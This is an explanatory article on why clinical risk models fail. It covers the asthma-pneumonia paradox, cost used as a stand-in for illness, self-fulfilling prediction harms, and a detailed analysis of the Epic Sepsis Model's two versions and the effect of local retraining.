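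Caruana and colleagues later analyzed data from 14,199 of the project's patients with a newer type of model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable and a few for pairs of variables. It was as readable as the logistic score and, with an AUROC of 0.857, slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried. Asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

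No choice of a and b helps here, because with any positive b, a patient with asthma still gets a lower risk than an otherwise identical patient without it. The model had no variable for where hospitals sent these patients. Adding intensive care as a variable would not have been enough, because a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient does not yet know whether that patient will go to intensive care. Presumably few asthmatic patients were treated at home, so there was also little data from which to estimate their risk there.

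The main fault was therefore that the model was trained to predict who died under the care they received, while the decision required the risk of dying without admission. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. Insurers want to know what will happen under usual care, which is what the model predicts.

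The repair still required context, since someone had to know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia and change its weight to zero or a positive number. Any doctor would know this, but the records could not show how large the new weight should be. Whether to change the weight for chest pain in the same way needed further investigation.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems use commercial scores to decide which patients get extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The developers had trained it to predict the cost of care instead of illness, and health systems spend less on Black patients at the same level of need because they have less access to care. The study estimated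 that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Two people may have equally severe diabetes, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $5,000. A model that ranks patients by predicted cost will put the first person ahead for extra help, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. Recalibration won't fix this, because it compares predictions with recorded costs, and those already match.

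The model was trained to predict the wrong thing, like a sepsis model trained on billing codes, so more facts about each patient would not help. The remedy is a label that measures health rather than spending. Missing context explains the error only in the sense that whoever chose the label needed to know how unequal access affects spending.

### When a correct prediction does harm

A risk score with the right label and an accurate ranking may still hurt patients once doctors act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and then treats only the patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours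 die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But radiotherapy was helping these patients, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

With invented numbers, the result looks like this.

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Alive at six months when all got radiotherapy | Alive at six months when the model decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
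| Fast-growing | 100 | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more people die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude the model had improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove the general result for a simple setting with one yes-or-no input, a treatment that doctors previously gave to everyone or to no one, and a threshold that now determines who gets it. If everyone used to receive a helpful treatment and the model reserves it for patients with a good outlook, AUROC stays the same or rises while the patients who no longer get it do worse. If no one used to receive the treatment and doctors begin to give it to high-risk patients, fewer of those patients have the event, AUROC can fall, and a hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

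Poor calibration after deployment can be a sign that a model is changing patients' outcomes, for better or worse. In the example, patients with a predicted survival of 40% now survive 20% of the time. The paper proves that, in its setting, a model can stay well calibrated after doctors start using it only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

This makes routine recalibration risky. Suppose doctors give statins to everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and among people predicted at 27%, the drugs cut the event rate to 12%. Recalibrating on the new records would lower those people's predictions to 12%, so they would fall below the threshold and lose the drugs that lowered their risk. At the cancer centre, recalibration would reduce predicted survival for patients with fast-growing tumours to 20% and make the harmful rule look better justified.

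The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. This doesn't show that the score does harm, since the treatment may indeed be futile for them. The paper recommends testing for harm with a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the score and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians.

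They also recommend models that predict what would happen under each treatment, which require either large randomised trials or records of every fact that influenced both doctors' past choices and patients' outcomes. If doctors had withheld radiotherapy from patients who looked frail, and the records omitted frailty, radiotherapy would appear more effective than it was. These models therefore need patient context in the training data as well as at the bedside.

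### Whether any model is validated

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that no test can settle whether a model works, because patients differ between places, staff measure things differently, and both change over time. One example is a model that predicts deaths from Covid-19 in hospital, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but in a new place the AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the number of deaths could be anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted number to nearly twice that number.

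EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, overestimated risk by more as time passed. In a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout. A hospital that had recalibrated the score in 2001 would have needed to do so again within a few years.

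Taken literally, the title is true but tells us little, because no finite number of tests guarantees the next result, for a model or for a drug. It also hides large differences in how thoroughly models have been tested. PREVENT, tested on millions of people in 21 outside datasets, deserves more initial trust than a score tested at one hospital, and the paper says that good results across dozens of varied settings would be reassuring. The paper argues more persuasively that, because a test describes a model in one place and period, a hospital should run its own test before using a model and keep checking afterwards. This argument doesn't depend on how many tasks the model can do, so it applies to broad models too.

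One rule of thumb is that an external test of a risk score needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group, so a hospital where 2% of ward patients have sepsis would need records of 5,000 to 10,000 patients. Such a test would have detected EuroSCORE's drift, but the care-management score could easily have passed it, because the test would have compared the score's predictions with the same recorded costs.

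## Why the Epic Sepsis Model failed outside its development data

Epic Systems released version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals were using it before independent researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it in 2021. At that time, 170 of Epic's customers used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The researchers found that it ranked patients by sepsis risk much less accurately than the company had reported. Other groups have since tested version 1 elsewhere and in different ways, so there is unusually good evidence about why it failed.

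### How version 1 works

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. Like the heart-risk scores, it adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability. The penalty matters only during training. In a common form, the software searches for the weights that maximise

Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] − λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A variable gets a large weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty costs. This reduces the risk that a model with many inputs will learn chance patterns. It does nothing about a pattern that is real in the training records but absent or useless elsewhere.

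Epic trained the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The inputs cover demographics, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The medications include antibiotics, which doctors usually order because they already suspect an infection. The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and Epic suggested that hospitals set the warning threshold between 5 and 8.

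Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's developers used billing codes to label sepsis cases and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

An earlier study, co-written by an Epic employee, had already suggested problems with the model. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) examined 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals, which had licensed the model in 2017. The study also used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early-warning score the hospitals already used. But the model reached the warning threshold a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate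 test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

### The Michigan test

Wong and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's academic medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The hospital issued warnings when the score reached 6.

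| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value). Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment a warning might have sped up.

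Epic objected to how the hospital had used the model. Its spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but that doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. The spokesperson also said the study had skipped the tuning that should come before use. Epic told TechTarget that clinicians might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

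The 183 patients are a potential benefit, but a higher threshold would have reduced false warnings only by missing more than 67% of cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC. Another study, at five hospitals in 2019 and 2020, tested thresholds of 8 to 10. TechTarget reports that at those thresholds the model had better specificity than three simpler scores, but missed a larger share of true cases than two of them and flagged patients later. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the model seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had recognised it and acted.

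Wong and colleagues also found poor calibration, which a hospital could have corrected by recalibration without improving the ranking.

### Billing codes as the label

Coders assign billing codes after a patient leaves, based on the doctors' notes. Suppose 100 patients at a hospital have sepsis and the doctors recognise 80 of them. Probably at most those 80 will get the sepsis code, and the other 20 will enter the training data as patients without sepsis. The developers then fit the model to give low scores to the patients a warning would help most. Singh pointed out that billing habits also vary between hospitals and departments, so a model trained on codes from three health systems partly reflects their billing habits.

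The label's contribution to the drop from Epic's figures is harder to determine. The AUROC was 0.73 with billing codes in Colorado and 0.63 with mostly clinical criteria in Michigan, but the two studies also differed in their patients and in which predictions they counted. The Michigan definition also relied partly on billing codes. It counted a patient as septic if the case met the Centers for Disease Control's surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. A direct test would be to retrain version 1 on clinical criteria and compare it with the original on the same patients, which none of these studies did.

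The definition of sepsis used can change a model's measured accuracy. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three clinical definitions to the same 198,494 encounters. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC of version 2 of Epic's model from 0.85 to 0.94.

Clinical criteria also do not always identify the moment when a warning would be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) presented case descriptions to 153 clinicians at three medical centres. The times at which they would have started treatment differed from the Sepsis-3 onset times. Replacing billing codes with Sepsis-3 therefore removes one source of error but does not settle when a model should give a warning.

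### Clinicians' suspicion as an input

A model that uses doctors' orders as an input can look better than it is. In a hypothetical case, a doctor sees a woman on the ward who looks grey and confused, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. Before the orders, the model's total for her was −3.2, which corresponds to a risk of 3.9% and a score of 4. The orders add 0.8 to the total, which raises the risk to 8.3% and triggers a warning. If she meets the criteria for sepsis an hour later, a study will count the warning as correct and early, even though it gave the doctor no new information.

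Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy depended on scores from after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, with sepsis in 4.9%. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The team calculated accuracy three times from the highest score each patient had reached by a given point, moving that point earlier each time.

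| Predictions counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

With all predictions included, the AUROC was above the range Epic had reported, even though the study used clinical criteria instead of billing codes. But when the model was evaluated only on predictions made before the first order, it ranked patients no better than chance.

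The loss of orders as inputs explains only part of the fall to 0.47, because other information is also scarcer earlier in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order, while version 1's fell by 0.15 over the same interval. This roughly suggests that more than half of version 1's loss would have happened to a model that ignored orders, and that the rest came from its dependence on clinicians.

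Using each patient's highest score may also distort the figures. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, while patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five. At one score every 20 minutes, that is up to about 260 chances to reach a high score, compared with about 15. This difference would lower the AUROC when only predictions made before sepsis count. When all predictions count, the AUROC would rise, because patients with sepsis stayed longest, for a median of 268 hours, and so had the most chances. The true difference between the first and last rows is therefore probably smaller than 0.87 versus 0.47.

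The model's performance depended more on orders for tests than on orders for treatment. Counting only predictions made before the first blood culture order reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, whereas counting only those made before the first order for fluids reduced it to 0.61. Blood culture orders are informative because doctors tend to place them when they strongly suspect a serious infection. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that the team suspected some of the model's inputs encoded clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

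In the usual kind of data leakage, a model is tested with facts from the future, such as a discharge code. Here, the order was already in the record when version 1 calculated the score. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that checks on timing will therefore miss the problem. A test at a second hospital will also miss it if doctors there order cultures when they are worried. The paper recommends that researchers choose in advance an observable sign that doctors have recognized the illness, such as the first order for a relevant test, and report the model's accuracy before that sign appears.

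Yang and colleagues also cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models used only administrative data and records of care-team activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes. The models' accuracy came close to published results for models that use the full record, so what staff do for a patient is evidently a good guide to what will happen to that patient. A hospital could use such a model to plan beds or staffing even if doctors already know which patients are at risk, but an early warning is much less useful when they do.

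### Sicker patients are harder to rank

The model's accuracy also varied with the patients a hospital treated. Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared version 1's accuracy at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several chronic illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers thought that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. For example, a cancer patient on chemotherapy may have a fast pulse, a fever and an abnormal white cell count for reasons other than sepsis.

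The explanation is plausible, but nine hospitals is a small sample, and a hospital with many cancer patients will probably also have more sepsis and more chronic illness. The comparison therefore can't show which of the three matters most.

Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. The models may well rank patients by risk better there, but sepsis is also rarer, which lowers PPV, so staff might still have to check more patients for each case they find.

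### Whether Michigan was unusual

A large academic centre with many very sick patients might be a hard place for any sepsis model. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 in a very different setting, the emergency departments of two public hospitals in Houston. They studied 145,885 visits in 2023, using Sepsis-3 and a threshold of 6. The software showed a pop-up warning in 4.9% of visits. For sepsis within the next six hours, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Among patients with sepsis who got a warning, half got it only after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero.

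The figures from Houston are uncertain. Ostermayer and colleagues report that 550 patients developed sepsis within six hours of a warning, but elsewhere they report that 1,126 were warned in the six hours before onset. The larger number would raise PPV to about 16%, which is still low. Clinicians could also see the warnings, so some may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the study then used to define sepsis. Ostermayer and colleagues suspected that the model did badly partly because most of the patients were Hispanic or Black and probably differed from those in Epic's training data. They did not report accuracy by ethnic group, so this is a guess. Their claim that Epic used lactate values to define sepsis conflicts with Singh's account, and the Colorado paper they cite for it used billing codes as its outcome.

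Results elsewhere were sometimes much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran version 1 silently at four health systems, including Michigan, while staff used its successor. Version 1's AUROC for predicting sepsis before it was present ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, its PPV was between 7% and 14%, so even where the model ranked patients well, at least six in seven warnings were false.

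*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) covers 22 studies with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites and reports an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic's scores for unplanned readmission and end-of-life care also did worse than the company's reported ranges, so the gap was not limited to sepsis or to Michigan. An Epic spokesperson replied that the studies mostly tested first-generation models, and that the finding in favour of local testing agrees with the company's advice to customers. That is a fair defence of the newer models, but more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

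### What buyers could see

Epic denied that version 1 was secret, telling Fierce Healthcare that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and inputs, and that a customer website held accuracy figures and training information. A careful buyer could therefore have noticed that antibiotics were an input. Researchers outside those hospitals could not, and Wong and colleagues criticised the spread of models whose performance documents are confidential and have not been peer reviewed. Kamran and colleagues describe the three health systems that supplied the training data as anonymous, which makes it hard for a hospital to judge how closely its patients resemble those in the training data.

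A hospital could not learn from the formula or Epic's accuracy figures how well the model would rank its own patients. It had to compare those patients' scores with their outcomes. In an editorial published alongside the Michigan study, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to employ data scientists who can run such tests. They also warned that more complex models might be impossible for hospitals to validate. This seems overstated, since calculating an AUROC takes only the scores and the outcomes, however complex the model is, though complexity does make it harder to find out why a model fails. In 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues wrote that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without local testing.

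In January 2024, the US federal office that certifies health-records software published a final rule requiring some disclosure about decision support tools (ONC, 2024). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what developers had to provide by the end of that year, including who developed and paid for a tool, its intended use, the uses it is not meant for, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to read this information in plain language. The disclosure requirement covers predictive tools supplied as part of certified software, and it still applied in January 2026, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

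The same office has proposed to abolish these "model card" requirements. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), announced in December 2025 and open for comment until February 27, 2026, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria to reduce costs for developers and providers. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the model-card requirements would end on the day a final rule appears. A good description of the training data might have alerted a buyer in 2018 to the billing-code label, but the buyer would still have needed to test the model on its own patients.

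### Which causes were missing context

Epic's developers chose a label that left out the cases doctors missed, and inputs that recorded what doctors already suspected. Neither design fault was a lack of facts about the patient. The orders gave the model some patient context indirectly, because a doctor who orders a blood culture may be responding to something that no data field records, such as a grey face, but a doctor who has already ordered the culture no longer needs the warning.

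Case mix is the clearest example of missing institutional context. Version 1 used the same weights everywhere, whether a hospital treated mostly routine cases or many patients with cancer. The vendor's billing data also reflected the habits of three institutions, and customers could not find out which institutions they were.

It is less clear whether version 1 lacked important patient context. The Michigan comparison model, which used vital signs and nursing scores, also ranked patients no better than chance before the first order, so clinicians may have been acting on information missing from the structured data. But when both versions of Epic's model scored the same patients at four health systems, version 2 ranked them better, even before clinicians had ordered tests or treatment. Each site had trained version 2 on its own structured records, so those records already contained useful information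 that version 1 used poorly.

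## What changed when sepsis models were trained on each hospital's records

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. Like version 1, it does one task with a fixed list of inputs, so it is still a narrow model. Epic changed the label from billing codes to Sepsis-3 and the method from logistic regression to gradient-boosted trees, and it let customers train the model on their own records. This created a kind of natural experiment. If version 1 failed because it lacked information about the hospitals using it, a model trained on their records should do better without being any broader.

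### How local retraining works

According to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic chose the 66 inputs for version 2 of its sepsis model from 900 candidates. Epic also fixes the model's structure and training settings, and the hospital supplies the records used to train it.

Dutta and colleagues describe training Epic's model on local records at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system with two large academic centres, five community hospitals and two very small ones. The team first matched each of the model's inputs to where Mass General Brigham stored that information. They then trained the model on about 250,000 adult encounters from the first five months of 2023 and tested it on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024. Clinicians did not see the scores during the test.

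Training builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 30 of whom had sepsis. Everyone starts with a total of −3.48, the logit of 3%. The software then searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates the patients whose risk it has underestimated from those whose risk it has overestimated. Here the question might be whether lactate is above 2 mmol/L. Of the 100 patients above that level, 20 had sepsis, but the model predicted only three cases. Of the other 900, 10 had sepsis and it predicted 27. Each group's total then changes by

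step × (actual cases − predicted cases) / Σ p(1 − p)

where p is each patient's current predicted risk and the sum covers the group. With a step of 0.1, the high-lactate group gains 0.1 × 17 / (100 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 0.58, and its predicted risk rises from 3% to 5.3%. The other group loses 0.06 and falls to 2.8%. The next tree works on the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of trees. The small step keeps any one tree from having too much influence.

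A decision tree checks several variables in sequence, so the effect of one can depend on another. A high white cell count might raise the score a lot for most patients but only a little for a patient with cancer. Version 1 had one weight per variable, which it applied to every patient.

A model trained on local records can also learn a hospital's testing habits. At Mass General Brigham, the software left most missing values blank, so a tree could treat a missing lactate result as information. A missing result suggests that nobody was worried if doctors test only the patients they are worried about, but it reveals little if they test nearly everyone. Recalibration cannot make this adjustment because it leaves the order of the patients unchanged. But testing partly reflects clinicians' suspicion, so local training could also reproduce one of version 1's faults.

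A "local" model is often trained on the records of a whole health system. Mass General Brigham trained one model for all nine of its hospitals. The two smallest hospitals together had only 102 cases of sepsis during the test, probably too few to train a model of their own. The shared model ranked patients about equally well at academic, community and small hospitals, with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.89.

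### Four health systems

The largest test of version 2 appeared in February 2026. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four trained version 2 on their own past records before switching it on. The researchers counted only scores recorded before a patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and they compared the sites at whatever threshold caught 60% of cases.

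| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic centre | One academic centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Cases beginning in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
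| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Version 2's warnings were also more often correct, but even in Oregon about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis.

Even after local training, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. One likely reason is that sepsis was harder to distinguish from other illness at Michigan, so fewer septic patients reached high scores. The scores are also not probabilities, and at Mass General Brigham a score of 60 did not correspond to a 60% risk. A hospital that retrains the model therefore still has to choose its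 own threshold by testing.

The last row of the table means the model covers fewer sepsis cases than it appears to. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining patients catches only about 42% of the total. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no warning. But how quickly a laboratory can return a blood count depends on staffing and workflow, so training on old records cannot make the result available sooner.

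### Separating local training from the other changes

The four-system study shows that version 2 is better than version 1, but not why, because the label and the algorithm changed at the same time as every site retrained the model. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how version 2 would have performed without local training. They also measured both versions against Sepsis-3, which Epic had used as the training label for version 2 but not version 1. To isolate the effect of local training, researchers would have to score the same patients with version 2 as Epic ships it and with the same model after retraining.

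The closest substitute is a test of the "global" form of version 2, without local training, at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals in the Boston area. In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 over 31,951 hospitalisations, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported at its three internal test sites. So version 2 kept its accuracy at Tufts, whereas version 1's accuracy at Michigan had fallen well below Epic's figures. This suggests that the new label, inputs and algorithm account for much of the improvement in ranking.

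Local training may have reduced false warnings. At Tufts, the model caught 62% of cases with a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false warnings for each true one. At Mass General Brigham, the locally trained model caught 60% of cases with a PPV of 20%, or four false warnings for each true one. Sepsis was about equally common in the two groups, at 3.3% and 2.9%. But the studies differed in their patients, which scores they counted and how they defined sepsis, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the effect of local training.

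Another weakness of the four-system results is that staff could see version 2's warnings. A warning might have led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, both of which the study's version of Sepsis-3 requires, so it could have helped create the case it appeared to predict. Wong and colleagues answer that the rate of sepsis did not rise after the switch and that staff had already received warnings from version 1. The results at Tufts and Mass General Brigham, where nobody saw the scores, were in the same range, which makes a large distortion unlikely.

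### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues used the same model and patients and changed only the definition of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is the usual choice in research. SEP-1 comes from the rules American hospitals follow when reporting the quality of their sepsis care to the government. The Centers for Disease Control uses the Adult Sepsis Event definition to track how common sepsis is.

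| Definition | Sepsis begins with | Cases | AUROC | Average PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Two or more signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition of sepsis, almost as much as it varied across the four health systems. It was highest on SEP-1, although the hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3. The average PPV, which here is the area under the precision-recall curve, was highest on Sepsis-3, partly because that definition produced more than twice as many cases.

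The high AUROC on SEP-1 may be partly circular. SEP-1 relies on pulse, temperature, breathing rate and white cell count, the kinds of measurements the model uses, so a patient's score should rise as she comes closer to meeting the definition. Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, sepsis began a median of 1.7 hours after arrival, compared with 5.8 hours under SEP-1. The earlier onset leaves less time to collect the data a prediction needs.

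The definition of sepsis also determines whether a warning counts as early. Suppose the woman recovering from bowel surgery has a fast pulse and a fever, and her blood pressure drops at 1:00. The model issues a warning at 3:00, and a doctor orders blood cultures and antibiotics at 4:00. Under SEP-1, the sepsis began at 1:00, so the warning was two hours late. Under Sepsis-3 as Dutta and colleagues applied it, the sepsis began at 4:00, so the warning was an hour early. If the doctor had blamed the surgery and ordered nothing, she would not have counted as a Sepsis-3 case, and the warning would have been recorded as false even if she had an infection.

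Studies that use the same named definition of sepsis can still set its starting time differently. At Mass General Brigham, Sepsis-3 onset was the time of the culture or the antibiotics. In the four-system study, it was the time the patient first met the full criteria. At Tufts, the definition required culture and antibiotic orders and a rise in qSOFA, a simplified version of the SOFA score. An AUROC therefore means little without the definition, the starting time and the group of patients. Comparing two models on the same patients is safer, but the choice of definition can still favour one of them.

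The mix of patients matters as much as the definition. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and sepsis was very rare among them. These patients are easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 4,328 of the 5,832 Sepsis-3 cases, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less, so these systems probably also had many patients who went straight home. This may explain some of their advantage over Michigan and Oregon.

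### Before the first lactate order

Version 1 ranked patients no better than chance once researchers removed scores produced after clinicians began to act. Version 2 did much better on a similar test, in which Wong and colleagues moved the start of each sepsis case back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

The Mass General Brigham results are harder to interpret. Removing scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but this study counted Sepsis-3 as beginning with the culture or the antibiotics, so there was almost nothing to remove. The first lactate order is a more informative cutoff, because doctors can order lactate before cultures or antibiotics. Removing scores from after that order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless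 write in their discussion that they found no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis.

The drop to 0.75 may not be entirely due to clinicians' suspicion. Average PPV rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis, as would be expected if the remaining patients were sicker and had sepsis more often. A sicker group is also harder to rank, as the figures for admitted patients show. If the analysis left out patients who never had a lactate test, the AUROC could have fallen even for a model that did not use doctors' orders. The result fits both a model that gives real early warning and one that still depends partly on what doctors do. Version 2's inputs still include procedures and medications given.

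### A model moved from Duke to Ohio

Researchers tested Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital switched on in 2018, in another organisation. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes it as a deep-learning model, which passes its inputs through many layers of calculation, and says that Duke designed it for the emergency department. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio.

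The AUROC was above 0.90 at all four of Summa's emergency departments, and the average PPV was close to that of Epic's locally trained model at Mass General Brigham. Valan and colleagues conclude that the model transfers across regions and populations with little variation. If a model from an academic hospital in North Carolina can do this well in Ohio community hospitals, knowledge of the local institution may not always be necessary.

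The test covered only emergency departments, where Epic's model also did best. Sepsis Watch's inputs include medications, so some of its accuracy may again come from clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Testing it in a second health system would not necessarily reveal this. According to the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, strong results across different health systems remain uncommon among sepsis models.

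### Differences inside one hospital

Accuracy can vary as much between departments as between health systems. Spanish researchers trained BIAlert, a sepsis model, on the records of a single 450-bed hospital in Palma de Mallorca. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026), in *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, found that its AUROC was 0.975 in the emergency department, 0.945 on surgical wards, 0.880 on medical wards and 0.857 in intensive care. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was also highest in the emergency department, at 0.90, compared with 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

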